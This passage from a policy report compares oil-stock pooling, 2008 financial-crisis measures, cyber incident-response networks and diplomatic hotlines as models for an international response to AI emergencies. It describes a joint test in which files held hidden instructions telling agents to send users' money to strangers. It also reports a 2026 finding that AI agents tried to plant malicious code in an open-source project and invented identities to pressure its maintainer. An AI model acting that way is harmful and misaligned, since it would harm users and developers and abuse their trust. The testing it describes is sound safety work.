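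The importing countries dealt with the producers separately. Britain and France were on the producers' list of friendly countries, and neither wanted to lose that status by openly sending oil to the Dutch. Japan called on Israel to withdraw from occupied territory and sent its deputy prime minister to the Middle East with offers of aid. In December the producers exempted Japan from further cuts. France sought long-term supplies from Saudi Arabia, and Britain agreed to exchange industrial goods for Iranian oil. These deals mainly affected who got the oil and did little to increase the supply that winter.

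Oil companies did more to share oil than governments did. They sent non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil to other countries, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. British Prime Minister Edward Heath pressed BP and Shell to favour Britain, but they refused, even though his government owned nearly half of BP.

### The agency's rules

Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, but France stayed out until 1992. Members must hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*. The government can own the oil or require companies to store it.

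The founding agreement also requires all members to cut consumption and share the remaining oil by a formula if they lose, or can expect to lose, 7% of their normal supply. The agency's staff determine whether the loss has reached 7%. The measures then take effect unless a large weighted majority votes to stop them, so no single government can block the response.

Members have never used this sharing system. Its trigger was based on lost supply, which made it badly suited to the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. The revolution removed only about 4% of world supply, but the price more than doubled as companies and governments rushed to stockpile oil. Kilian and colleagues attribute that increase more to fear of a major disruption than to the actual loss.

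In 1984 members added a more flexible procedure, which lets them agree to release stocks without waiting for a 7% loss. They have used it six times.

| Year | Disruption | Volume agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day, including cuts in consumption |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 182.7 million barrels, in two releases |
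| 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

### The release of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz soon fell by more than 90%. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 11 March, the day after an emergency meeting, all 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release emergency oil stocks. According to the IEA (2026), members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government orders.

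Japan announced it would release oil without waiting for the International Energy Agency's formal approval, according to The Business Times' *IEA announces record release of strategic stocks in response to Iran war*. Acting alone did no harm here, because a country that releases oil early adds to everyone's supply.

The IEA's later list of contributions (2026) totals 426 million barrels. The United States promised 172 million and Japan 80 million, together almost 60% of the total, while Luxembourg promised 0.1 million. Canada and Mexico offered extra production instead of stored oil.

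The agreement let each member choose a timetable that suited its "national circumstances". By 7 October, members had released about 325 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). That averages about 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision, compared with the 20 million that normally passed through the strait.

The slow pace led to a dispute between members. The Trump administration told Germany and France to draw down their diesel stocks or face a possible ban on American diesel exports, according to three people quoted in Reuters' *US tells France and Germany to release diesel stocks* (2026). US officials believed that the two countries had not fully kept earlier promises, and the president wanted lower fuel prices before the November elections. The United States, the largest contributor to the pool, was threatening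 its partners with an insulating measure of the kind that shared reserves are supposed to make unnecessary.

On 2 October, a day after that report, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed to release 100 million barrels immediately. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA* notes that the group did not say whether this included oil still outstanding from March. According to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), the IEA's governing board then agreed to speed up the remaining releases, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel.

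By mid-November, members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February. That included about 15 million barrels of diesel, nearly all from French and German government stocks, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*. American pressure may have helped, but Washington had reportedly asked the EU for much more diesel, 120 million barrels over six months. Members will probably exceed their original promise, almost a year after making it.

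### Did the releases lower prices?

Oil prices ended higher on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Trump faces limited gas-price options on Iran* (2026) cites a consultancy that saw the release as an official admission of how serious the crisis was. In 2012, members of the food-market forum had worried about sending the same signal.

Until June, the inflation-adjusted oil price mostly stayed between $90 and $110 a barrel. It fell almost to its pre-war level after the United States and Iran announced an agreement that partly reopened the strait, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Aftermath of the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026). Prices later rose again, and the main international benchmark was close to $96 on 13 November, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

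The movement of prices suggests that the strait mattered more than the stocks, but it cannot show how high prices would have gone without the release. Kilian and Zhou (2020), in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, address that problem for earlier crises with a statistical model of the world oil market, which separates the effects of U.S. reserve releases from those of other causes, such as changes in production and demand.

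The releases after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 lowered the price by only an estimated $2 a barrel after seven months. The estimated effect was $3 after Hurricane Katrina and $12 during the Libyan crisis. Private companies tended to add to their own stocks in the short run, which offset part of the government's release. The estimates cover only American oil, so they do not measure the full effect of the joint releases.

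Two US Treasury officials, Harris and Wolfram (2022), gave a more favourable estimate for 2022 in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*. They studied the release of 180 million barrels by the United States and 60 million by its partners. They estimated that it lowered petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon using one method, and by 38 cents using another. The range is equivalent to about $7 to $18 a barrel, at 42 gallons to the barrel. Harris and Wolfram worked for the administration that had ordered the release. An analyst quoted in E&E News' *Biden’s use of oil reserves overshadows past presidents* called the results reasonable but thought some of the assumptions "fairly heroic".

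Kilian and colleagues modelled a three-month loss of 20% of the world's oil supply in 2026. The loss cut annualised global growth by 2.9 percentage points in their model, while a 10% loss cut it by 1.6 points. The IEA's members released oil at a rate of only about 1.5% of world demand, which could soften the shock but not come close to halving it.

### Countries outside the agency

Countries outside the IEA have no duty to hold stocks, but they benefit if a release lowers the world price. These countries include China and India, two of the largest buyers of Gulf oil.

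In March, China's government banned exports of petrol, diesel and aviation fuel that had not cleared customs by the 11th, the day the IEA's members agreed to release their stocks. Dawn's *China orders immediate ban on March fuel exports, sources say* bases its report of the ban on four unnamed sources. According to The Business Times' *Shrinking China fuel stockpiles raise chance of export curbs*, China's restrictions deprived Asian buyers of fuel but helped hold down the price of crude. A likely reason is that refineries need less crude when they cannot export their fuel. Countries with their own refineries could benefit from cheaper crude, while those that import finished fuel lost a supplier.

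A poorer country that imports 100,000 barrels a day would need to hold 9 million barrels to meet the 90-day rule. The oil would cost about $860 million at November's price, not including storage tanks. Even then the country might not qualify, because the IEA admits only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As a non-member, Kenya can buy oil on a market that the releases have calmed, but it has no claim on the stocks.

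### Ireland's guarantee

Banks can run short of cash much faster than countries run short of oil, because savers can move money abroad in minutes. On 30 September 2008, two weeks after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Ireland's government guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of six Irish banks. The guarantee was to last two years and covered about €440 billion, more than twice the country's annual output.

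Britain guaranteed only £35,000 per saver at each bank, so someone with £100,000 in a British bank could make it safer by moving it to an Irish one. The press soon reported such transfers. The total amount moved is uncertain, but each transfer weakened the bank that lost the deposit, even if that bank had previously been sound.

Other governments responded within days. Britain raised its deposit guarantee limit to £50,000, German Chancellor Angela Merkel promised that private savings were safe, and Denmark guaranteed all deposits. These steps protected savers at home, but each put pressure on countries that had promised less.

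On 7 October, EU finance ministers agreed to raise the minimum deposit guarantee from €20,000 to €50,000. Five days later, euro-area leaders agreed on common methods for rescuing banks, similar to a plan Britain had announced on 8 October. Governments would guarantee banks' new borrowing for a limited time and put public money into weak banks. Each country still had to pay for its own banks. Ireland could not afford this, and in late 2010 it accepted rescue loans from the EU, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and several countries, including Britain.

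### The Landsbanki freeze

About 300,000 people in Britain had savings with Icesave, the online brand of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. On 7 October 2008, Iceland's financial regulator took control of the failing bank. The regulator moved domestic deposits to a new state-owned bank but left foreign deposits in the old one. The British government feared that Iceland would repay its own savers and leave British ones with a loss.

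The next day, the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Act allows a freeze without any suspicion of terrorism if the Treasury reasonably believes that a foreign government or person has harmed the British economy or is likely to.

The order prohibited people in Britain from paying money to Landsbanki or releasing its funds without a licence. It also covered Landsbanki-related funds held by Iceland's government, central bank or regulator. It did not freeze the Icelandic state's other assets, but this distinction was easy to miss when the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Britain lifted the freeze in June 2009.

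Icelandic officials argued that the freezing order made foreign banks afraid to process any payment involving Iceland and helped destroy Kaupthing, the country's largest bank. The effect on payments is plausible, but the order cannot have brought down Landsbanki or Glitnir, the third large bank, because both had already failed. Kaupthing fell on 9 October, a day after Britain took over deposits at its British subsidiary under a different law. An inquiry set up by Iceland's parliament later put most of the blame on the banks' own rapid growth. The order probably made the aftermath worse, but Iceland would have had a banking crisis without it.

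Britain compensated Icesave's customers and asked Iceland to refund the minimum amount that European rules guaranteed. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in two referendums. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which applies European market rules to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, ruled for Iceland. The court found that the deposit law of the time required a guarantee scheme but did not oblige the state to pay when the collapse of a whole banking system overwhelmed the scheme.

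The ruling did not address whether the freeze was justified. By early 2016 Landsbanki's estate had repaid the deposit claims in full, partly because Iceland had put depositors ahead of other creditors. British ministers could not have known in October 2008 that this would happen.

### How a swap line works

After Lehman Brothers failed, European banks ran short of dollars, another shortage that their governments could not solve alone. Many of the banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American assets, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create euros for these banks, but only the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could create dollars.

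A swap line lets one central bank borrow another's currency. Suppose a German bank needs $100 million and one euro is worth $1.25.

1. The Federal Reserve gives the ECB $100 million and receives €80 million in return. They agree to reverse the exchange in 90 days at the same rate.
2. The ECB lends the $100 million to the German bank, which hands over bonds as security.
3. After 90 days, the German bank repays the $100 million with interest. At 2% a year, the interest is $500,000.
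4. The ECB returns the $100 million to the Federal Reserve, along with the interest, and gets its €80 million back.

Neither central bank gains or loses if the euro's value changes in the meantime. If the German bank fails, the ECB still owes the Federal Reserve the full amount. The ECB, which knows more about the bank, therefore bears the risk, and the Federal Reserve does not have to judge whether the bank is sound.

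The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines of the crisis in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008 it had lines with 14 central banks, having added those of Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore.

In mid-October 2008, the Federal Reserve removed the limits on its lending to the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan. These banks then had no need to draw early for fear that the supply would run out, an advantage that an oil reserve cannot offer. The Federal Reserve's lending to central banks peaked at about $580 billion that December, and they repaid all of it.

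Linda Goldberg, Craig Kennedy and Jason Miu concluded in 2011 that the swap lines had reduced the cost of borrowing dollars abroad. That effect is hard to isolate for 2008 because governments were rescuing banks at the same time. In a study published in 2022, Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis used a cleaner test from November 2011, when central banks cut the price of dollars from the swap lines by half a percentage point. The extra cost of obtaining dollars through currency markets fell for currencies with a swap line, compared with those without one. This supports the claim that the lines work, though the market was calmer than in 2008.

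### Joint action and who it left out

Six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England, announced interest-rate cuts together on 8 October 2008. Most cut by half a percentage point. Share prices in London and New York still fell that day, which suggests that cheaper credit could not reassure investors who doubted that banks would survive. Prices jumped on 13 October, after governments promised to support the banks directly. Britain joined the coordinated cut on the same day that it froze Landsbanki's assets, so it was working with other countries on one measure while acting alone on another.

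G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington that November. They promised to avoid new trade barriers for a year, but by March the World Bank had counted 47 restrictive measures by 17 G20 members. The leaders achieved more at their next summit, in April 2009. They agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion and to turn the Financial Stability Forum, a small body dominated by rich countries, into the Financial Stability Board, which includes the whole G20.

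The Board coordinates financial rules but cannot force a country to adopt them. One of the reforms was a scoring system for the world's most important banks. Chatham House points out that a high enough score automatically brings closer supervision and a requirement to hold more capital. Regulators therefore do not have to agree during a crisis on which banks are dangerous.

The response also depended on decisions a few powers made for everyone else. The Federal Reserve had refused a request from Iceland's central bank for a swap line, and reportedly refused Indonesia too. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that American banks' exposure to a country best predicted which emerging economies received one. The Federal Reserve could answer that it is accountable to Americans and that lending to other countries is the IMF's job. But IMF loans usually came with conditions, and no country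 used the quick-lending facility the IMF opened that October.

Chatham House similarly argues that poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little influence on the rules that followed, because advanced economies dominated the institutions that wrote them. The wider G20 gave China, India and Brazil a seat but did little for countries like Kenya.

Some Asian countries tried to reduce their dependence on Washington by creating a joint fund of $120 billion in 2010, which they later doubled. None of them drew on it when the pandemic struck in 2020, while South Korea and Singapore again used dollars from the Federal Reserve. To draw more than a set share of its allowance, a member must also have an IMF programme, which makes the fund less attractive in an emergency.

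### What an AI pool could contain

In an AI crisis, countries could pool computing power, specialist teams and money. Each member could require its data centres to reserve some capacity that hospitals and banks in any member country could use within hours, much as the 90-day rule requires stored oil. Specialist teams could help abroad when their own country is safe, but the pool would need spare teams in case an attack hits every member at once. A common fund could pay for defensive models such as Mythos, so that poorer members would not have to find the money during an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues call for investment in systems that distribute patches and shut models down. Those systems need to be ready in advance, but patches do not have to be rationed. It would be much harder to pool the developer's engineers, who know things about the faulty model that nobody else does, or the home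 state's legal power over the developer. Other countries would depend on the home state to use that power, as Europe's banks depended on the Federal Reserve for dollars. They would therefore need the home state to promise, before a crisis, that it will order the developer to act when the victims are abroad.

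## Networks of technical responders: cyber emergencies and the AI institutes

Before a home state can order a developer to act, someone must work out what went wrong and explain it to officials. Engineers in different countries have done this together during cyberattacks since about 1990, mostly without treaties. Nine countries and the EU have linked their AI institutes in a network, but they created it to compare testing methods, and it has no known procedure for emergencies.

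### How response teams exchange warnings

A computer emergency response team helps an organisation or a country deal with cyberattacks. If a hospital cannot open its files, the team examines the malicious program and looks for the flaw that let it in. It then advises the hospital on containing the attack and warns others who may have the same flaw. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh set up the first such team in 1988, after a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet.

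Other organisations soon set up their own teams, but a second worm in October 1989 showed how badly the teams communicated with each other. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries.

FIRST cannot order its members to share anything, so the exchange of warnings depends on trust. Two existing members must sponsor each new team, and one of them visits it to see how it works and how it protects confidential information. Each team names a representative and supplies an encryption key so that others can write to it securely. Members meet regularly, and regional groups practise together. National teams in the Asia-Pacific, for example, respond to a simulated attack every year.

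The sender of a warning can also limit how far it travels by using the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | The wider community of defenders, but not the public |
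| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose a team in Singapore finds an unpatched flaw in banking software. It can send the technical details to the software's maker under a red label, and tell banks which function to switch off in a message labelled amber. The labels have no legal force, but a team that leaks a red message may be left out of later ones.

Named contacts would have saved a few days in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could have written directly to the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national response team. But most of the delay came before OpenAI sent its email, and a contact list only helps once a developer has decided to use it.

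### WannaCry

WannaCry, the worm that locked files around the world on 12 May 2017, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and used it for hacking, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the worm mainly hit computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

In Britain it forced the National Health Service (NHS) to cancel appointments and operations. Wilkinson and colleagues write that over 34% of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, found their files encrypted. This overstates the infections. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, counted 80 of England's 236 trusts as disrupted, or 34%, but only 34 of them had infected computers. Some of the others had shut down their own systems because central advice came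 too late, so part of the disruption came from a lack of information. The government put the total cost to the NHS at £92 million, including about £72 million for computer support and repairs after the attack.

Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher in England, stopped most of the spread that same day. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it for about $11 to track infections. He did not know then that the worm was programmed to stop if the address answered. Registering the address prevented new infections but did not unlock any files.

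Infected computers now contacted Hutchins' server, which gave him a list of victims. He passed their internet addresses to the FBI and to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that alerts the owners of infected networks. Microsoft released free patches for versions of Windows it no longer supported. The EU's national response teams used their joint emergency procedures for the first time. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the sharing as informal but quick and effective. That description fits the engineers better than the hospitals, where some staff had to use WhatsApp on their own phones after the email systems went down.

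Some computers remained unpatched despite good warnings. Six weeks later, an attack called NotPetya used the same Windows flaw, among other methods, and caused billions of dollars in damage.

Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies and gave cyber risks a place in its central emergency unit. Reform was much weaker internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. Governments also had conflicting interests. A British minister could instruct British hospitals, but an international agreement would have had to include states that collect software flaws for their own attacks. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry, although the worm relied on an American tool.

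UN members accepted voluntary rules for cyberspace in 2015, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the WannaCry attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits. But a month after the attack, a UN group of government experts failed to agree on how to develop the rules further. A worldwide directory of national contacts for cyber incidents could have helped during WannaCry, but the UN didn't open one until 2024, seven years later.

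### Conficker

Companies have also organised a worldwide response themselves. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Researchers worked out the calculation, which depended on the date, and began registering the addresses before the worm's creators could.

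In early 2009, Microsoft, security firms, academic researchers and the registries that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, helped bring in registries from other countries.

The malware's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 110 registries. Each infected computer tried 500 of them at random. If the creators controlled just one address, they would reach 500/50,000, or 1%, of the infected computers that day, which is 10,000 per million. The group therefore needed help from nearly every registry within a few weeks, including national ones with no contractual obligation to take part.

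The US Department of Homeland Security paid for *Lessons Learned* (2010), the group's report on itself. The report identifies the group's main success as largely keeping the malware's authors from controlling the infected computers, and its main failure as being unable to get those computers cleaned. Millions were still infected in 2010. Members also complained that the US government had helped very little.

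The success is harder to judge than the failure, because nobody knows what the malware's creators would have done with the infected computers. They may have given up partly because so many people were watching. They also got around the blocked addresses in April 2009 by sending some computers an update through direct connections between infected machines.

### When security rules cut the links

FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and network equipment, in September 2019. The United States had placed the company on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations that May, and FIRST, which is registered in the United States, had to follow American export rules. FIRST said it had looked for another solution and hoped the suspension would be temporary.

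American export controls do not apply to published information, so Huawei's engineers could still read public warnings, but they lost access to the confidential exchanges in which teams discuss a flaw before criminals learn of it. Telephone companies in Africa, Asia and Europe used Huawei's equipment, and slower repairs could have left their customers exposed. There is no documented attack that the suspension made worse.

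Governments had already tried to avoid such problems. In December 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to cyber incidents from its controls on hacking software. But the exemption covers a type of technology, so it does not lift restrictions on particular companies.

In September 2021, China restricted the sharing of information about software flaws with people abroad. Its rule requires companies to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their own products within two days. People who find flaws may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

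A flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events, soon put the rule to a major test. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the ministry said it had heard about it that day from other organisations, 15 days after Apache. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

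Alibaba Cloud told Apache about the flaw. Security researchers elsewhere expect this, because the maker of a program is usually the one that can repair it. The rule allowed the company to tell Apache, and the two-day deadline seems to apply only to the program's maker, which here was Apache. After such a penalty, a cautious Chinese researcher might tell the ministry first.

The ministry had a good reason to want early notice, since Chinese companies needed to protect themselves too. But early notice also gives a government time to use an unrepaired flaw in its own attacks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, raised this concern but found no evidence that China had done this. The concern applies to other countries too. WannaCry, for example, relied on an American tool.

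### The network of AI institutes

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in May 2024, and its experts first met in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. In the network's mission statement, the members promised to work toward technical alignment on research, testing and guidance.

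In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation six months earlier. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that the center's tasks include assessing American and "adversary" AI systems for national security risks.

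Members have run three joint tests, and the third examined AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or if it refused the harmless job it had been given. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do any real damage.

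Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked how often those models were wrong. Britain led a separate part of the exercise on cyberattacks. Seah and colleagues treat the scores as less important than the lessons about how to test agents. The exercise improved testing methods but did not establish which agents are safe.

Common methods could still help in an emergency. If a hospital's agent misread orders only in Kiswahili, Kenya's institute could run the same tasks as Canada's and show where the results differed. Kenya had already written ten of the fraud tasks and worked on the Kiswahili version of the test. The comparison would take much longer if the two institutes first had to agree on what counted as a failure.

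The network has stayed focused on methods. At its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members largely agreed on basic principles, but the AI Security Institute noted that they had not settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Members completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a July meeting in Seoul.

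A single institute can publish findings quickly. In the summer of 2026, Britain's institute found during routine tests that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to insert malicious code into a free software project. The agents had also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute made this public about a week later, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). This was a favourable case because the institute ran the tests itself and did not have to ask a company for the records.

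The network as a whole does not appear to have an emergency mandate, a list of duty officers or joint drills. The British announcement of the network's new name and purpose covers only measurement and evaluation. In March 2026, Chatham House was still urging governments to give the network a role in crises. Staff who have run tests together know whom to call, which helps, but the person they call may be asleep or may lack permission to discuss a company's confidential model.

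National policy can also interrupt the exchange, as it did at FIRST. When Washington temporarily blocked early access to American models in September, the network's coordinator lost access. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2026) says that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members probably do the same for their own countries. But the American institute is closest to most of the leading developers, so the other members would lose the most if it stopped sharing.

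Chinese experts meet the network's members elsewhere. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a statement of research priorities after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. They included staff from a Chinese government research academy, the EU's AI Office, and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The statement's priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors agreed that such reporting deserves research, but did not set up a system for it.

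### What the OECD and the UN could do in a week

The OECD collects news reports about harm from AI in a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It can connect reports from several countries, but only after journalists have found the story, so it would have missed the Medicare break-in for three months. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common 29-item form for reporting incidents. It would let Brazil and Kenya compare their reports if governments adopted it before a crisis.

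The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from different fields and regions. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. According to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), the panel is meant to supply evidence, which the Dialogue turns into direction for policymakers. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

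| Body | What it could do within a week of an incident | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's member teams | Send technical warnings and help repair software | Export controls and limited knowledge of how AI models behave |
| Network of AI institutes | Test the model in several languages and compare results | Needs access to the model; no emergency procedure |
| OECD | Link press reports from different countries | Cannot see incidents that nobody has published |
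| UN scientific panel | Let individual members explain the evidence publicly | A joint assessment takes months |
| UN Global Dialogue | Very little between its meetings | Has no standing team of responders |

The UN bodies are still valuable for countries outside the institutes' network. Indonesia and Nigeria are not members of the network, but they can take part in the Dialogue and use the panel's reports. Those reports can also settle in advance some questions that would otherwise cause arguments during a crisis, such as which tests show that a model is out of control.

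About 400 scientists called in October for an international organisation to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). On 9 November, seven AI companies and several governments supported a French appeal for better incident reporting and for ways to interrupt models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Neither initiative has yet created a new contact for countries that need help in an emergency.

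### Can experts do more than advise?

An expert can tell a developer to switch off a model, but the developer can refuse. Engineers fighting the WannaCry and Conficker worms did not need the attackers' consent. Anyone could have registered the domain that stopped WannaCry, and the registries that blocked Conficker's domains had no reason to protect its creators. When a model runs on the developer's servers, nobody outside the company has a similar way to switch it off.

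Advice therefore works best when the recipient can act on it and wants to. A developer usually wants to stop an intruder who is misusing its model. It may be slower to accept that its most profitable product is at fault, especially if the evidence comes from a small foreign institute. The Conficker working group faced a milder form of this problem because it could not make millions of owners clean their computers.

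Some AI institutes are close to people who can give orders. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Claude Fable 5. The EU's AI Office is a member of the network, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU. In the invented hospital case, Kenya's institute could send its test results to Canada's, which could take them to a minister in Ottawa. The minister would still need the legal power to act and a willingness to use it for patients in Kenya.

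Giving technical teams the power to punish could make them less useful. Companies tell response teams about embarrassing failures partly because the teams want to fix the problem and do not impose fines. The Log4j penalty shows how reporting can become risky when the authority that collects reports also punishes those who report late. UN members recognised a related danger in their 2015 rules, which say states should not attack each other's response teams or use their own for attacks. A separate authority can give the orders, provided the experts know which official to call at any hour and that official has agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough to justify them.

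## Direct lines between rival powers

Experts who have run tests together have some reason to believe each other about what went wrong, but rival governments often have no such reason. If an American company's agent accidentally shut down part of China's power grid, officials in Beijing could mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate before Washington had heard about the shutdown. Washington could use a direct line to warn Beijing within minutes and say it had not ordered the shutdown, but Beijing would not have to answer the call or believe the explanation.

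### When a message is worth believing

Suppose that when the power fails, Chinese officials consider an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then says it was an accident. It would certainly say so if that were true, but it would also say so in 80% of attacks. The message then lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

The message is more persuasive if it gives the agent's internet addresses and the time the developer will switch the agent off, because Chinese engineers can check both. If a deliberate attacker would reveal these facts only 10% of the time, the probability of an attack falls to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). The percentages are illustrative, but a line between rivals works better with technical staff at both ends.

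### Three older arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The hotline carried typed messages, although it is popularly imagined as a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation. Operators tested the link every hour.

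The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check this.

The hotline achieved much less in December 1979, when President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called this false, since Soviet forces had just killed the president who had supposedly invited them.

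The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely and practised attacks, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement set rules for such encounters. When the US-China maritime consultations began in 1998, they provided for meetings but set no rules.

| | Moscow–Washington hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US-China maritime consultations |
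|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1963 | 1972 | 1998 |
| Who talks | National leaders | Naval officers | Military officers |
| Rules of conduct | None | No mock attacks on ships; signals before manoeuvres; three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises | None at first; non-binding rules since 2014 |
| Routine contact | Hourly tests | Yearly review | Yearly meeting and working groups |
| A failure | Brezhnev's answer about Afghanistan | Deliberate collisions in the Black Sea in 1988 | Suspension from August 2022 to April 2024 |

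The sea agreement has the best evidence of success. By the US Navy's count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The figures come from only one side, and better relations in the 1970s would probably have reduced the number anyway. But the count was lower in the early 1980s even though relations were bad again by then and the Soviet navy was operating far from home more often.

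In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in waters that Moscow claimed near Crimea. The two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there, and rules on safe sailing could not settle that.

### When China did not answer

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people on board. American diplomats and officers tried for hours to reach their Chinese contacts, who did not answer. The two countries' maritime consultations, then three years old, included no procedure for an emergency.

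In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

In 2001 the Chinese leadership may simply have needed time to establish the facts and agree on what to say. Some Chinese officials also object to crisis lines on principle. They see American patrols near China's coast as the danger, and think making them safer is like giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Washington replies that international law allows the patrols. Beijing could make the same objection to an AI line if it thinks the main danger is American companies' race to build stronger models.

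### Why routine meetings may matter more

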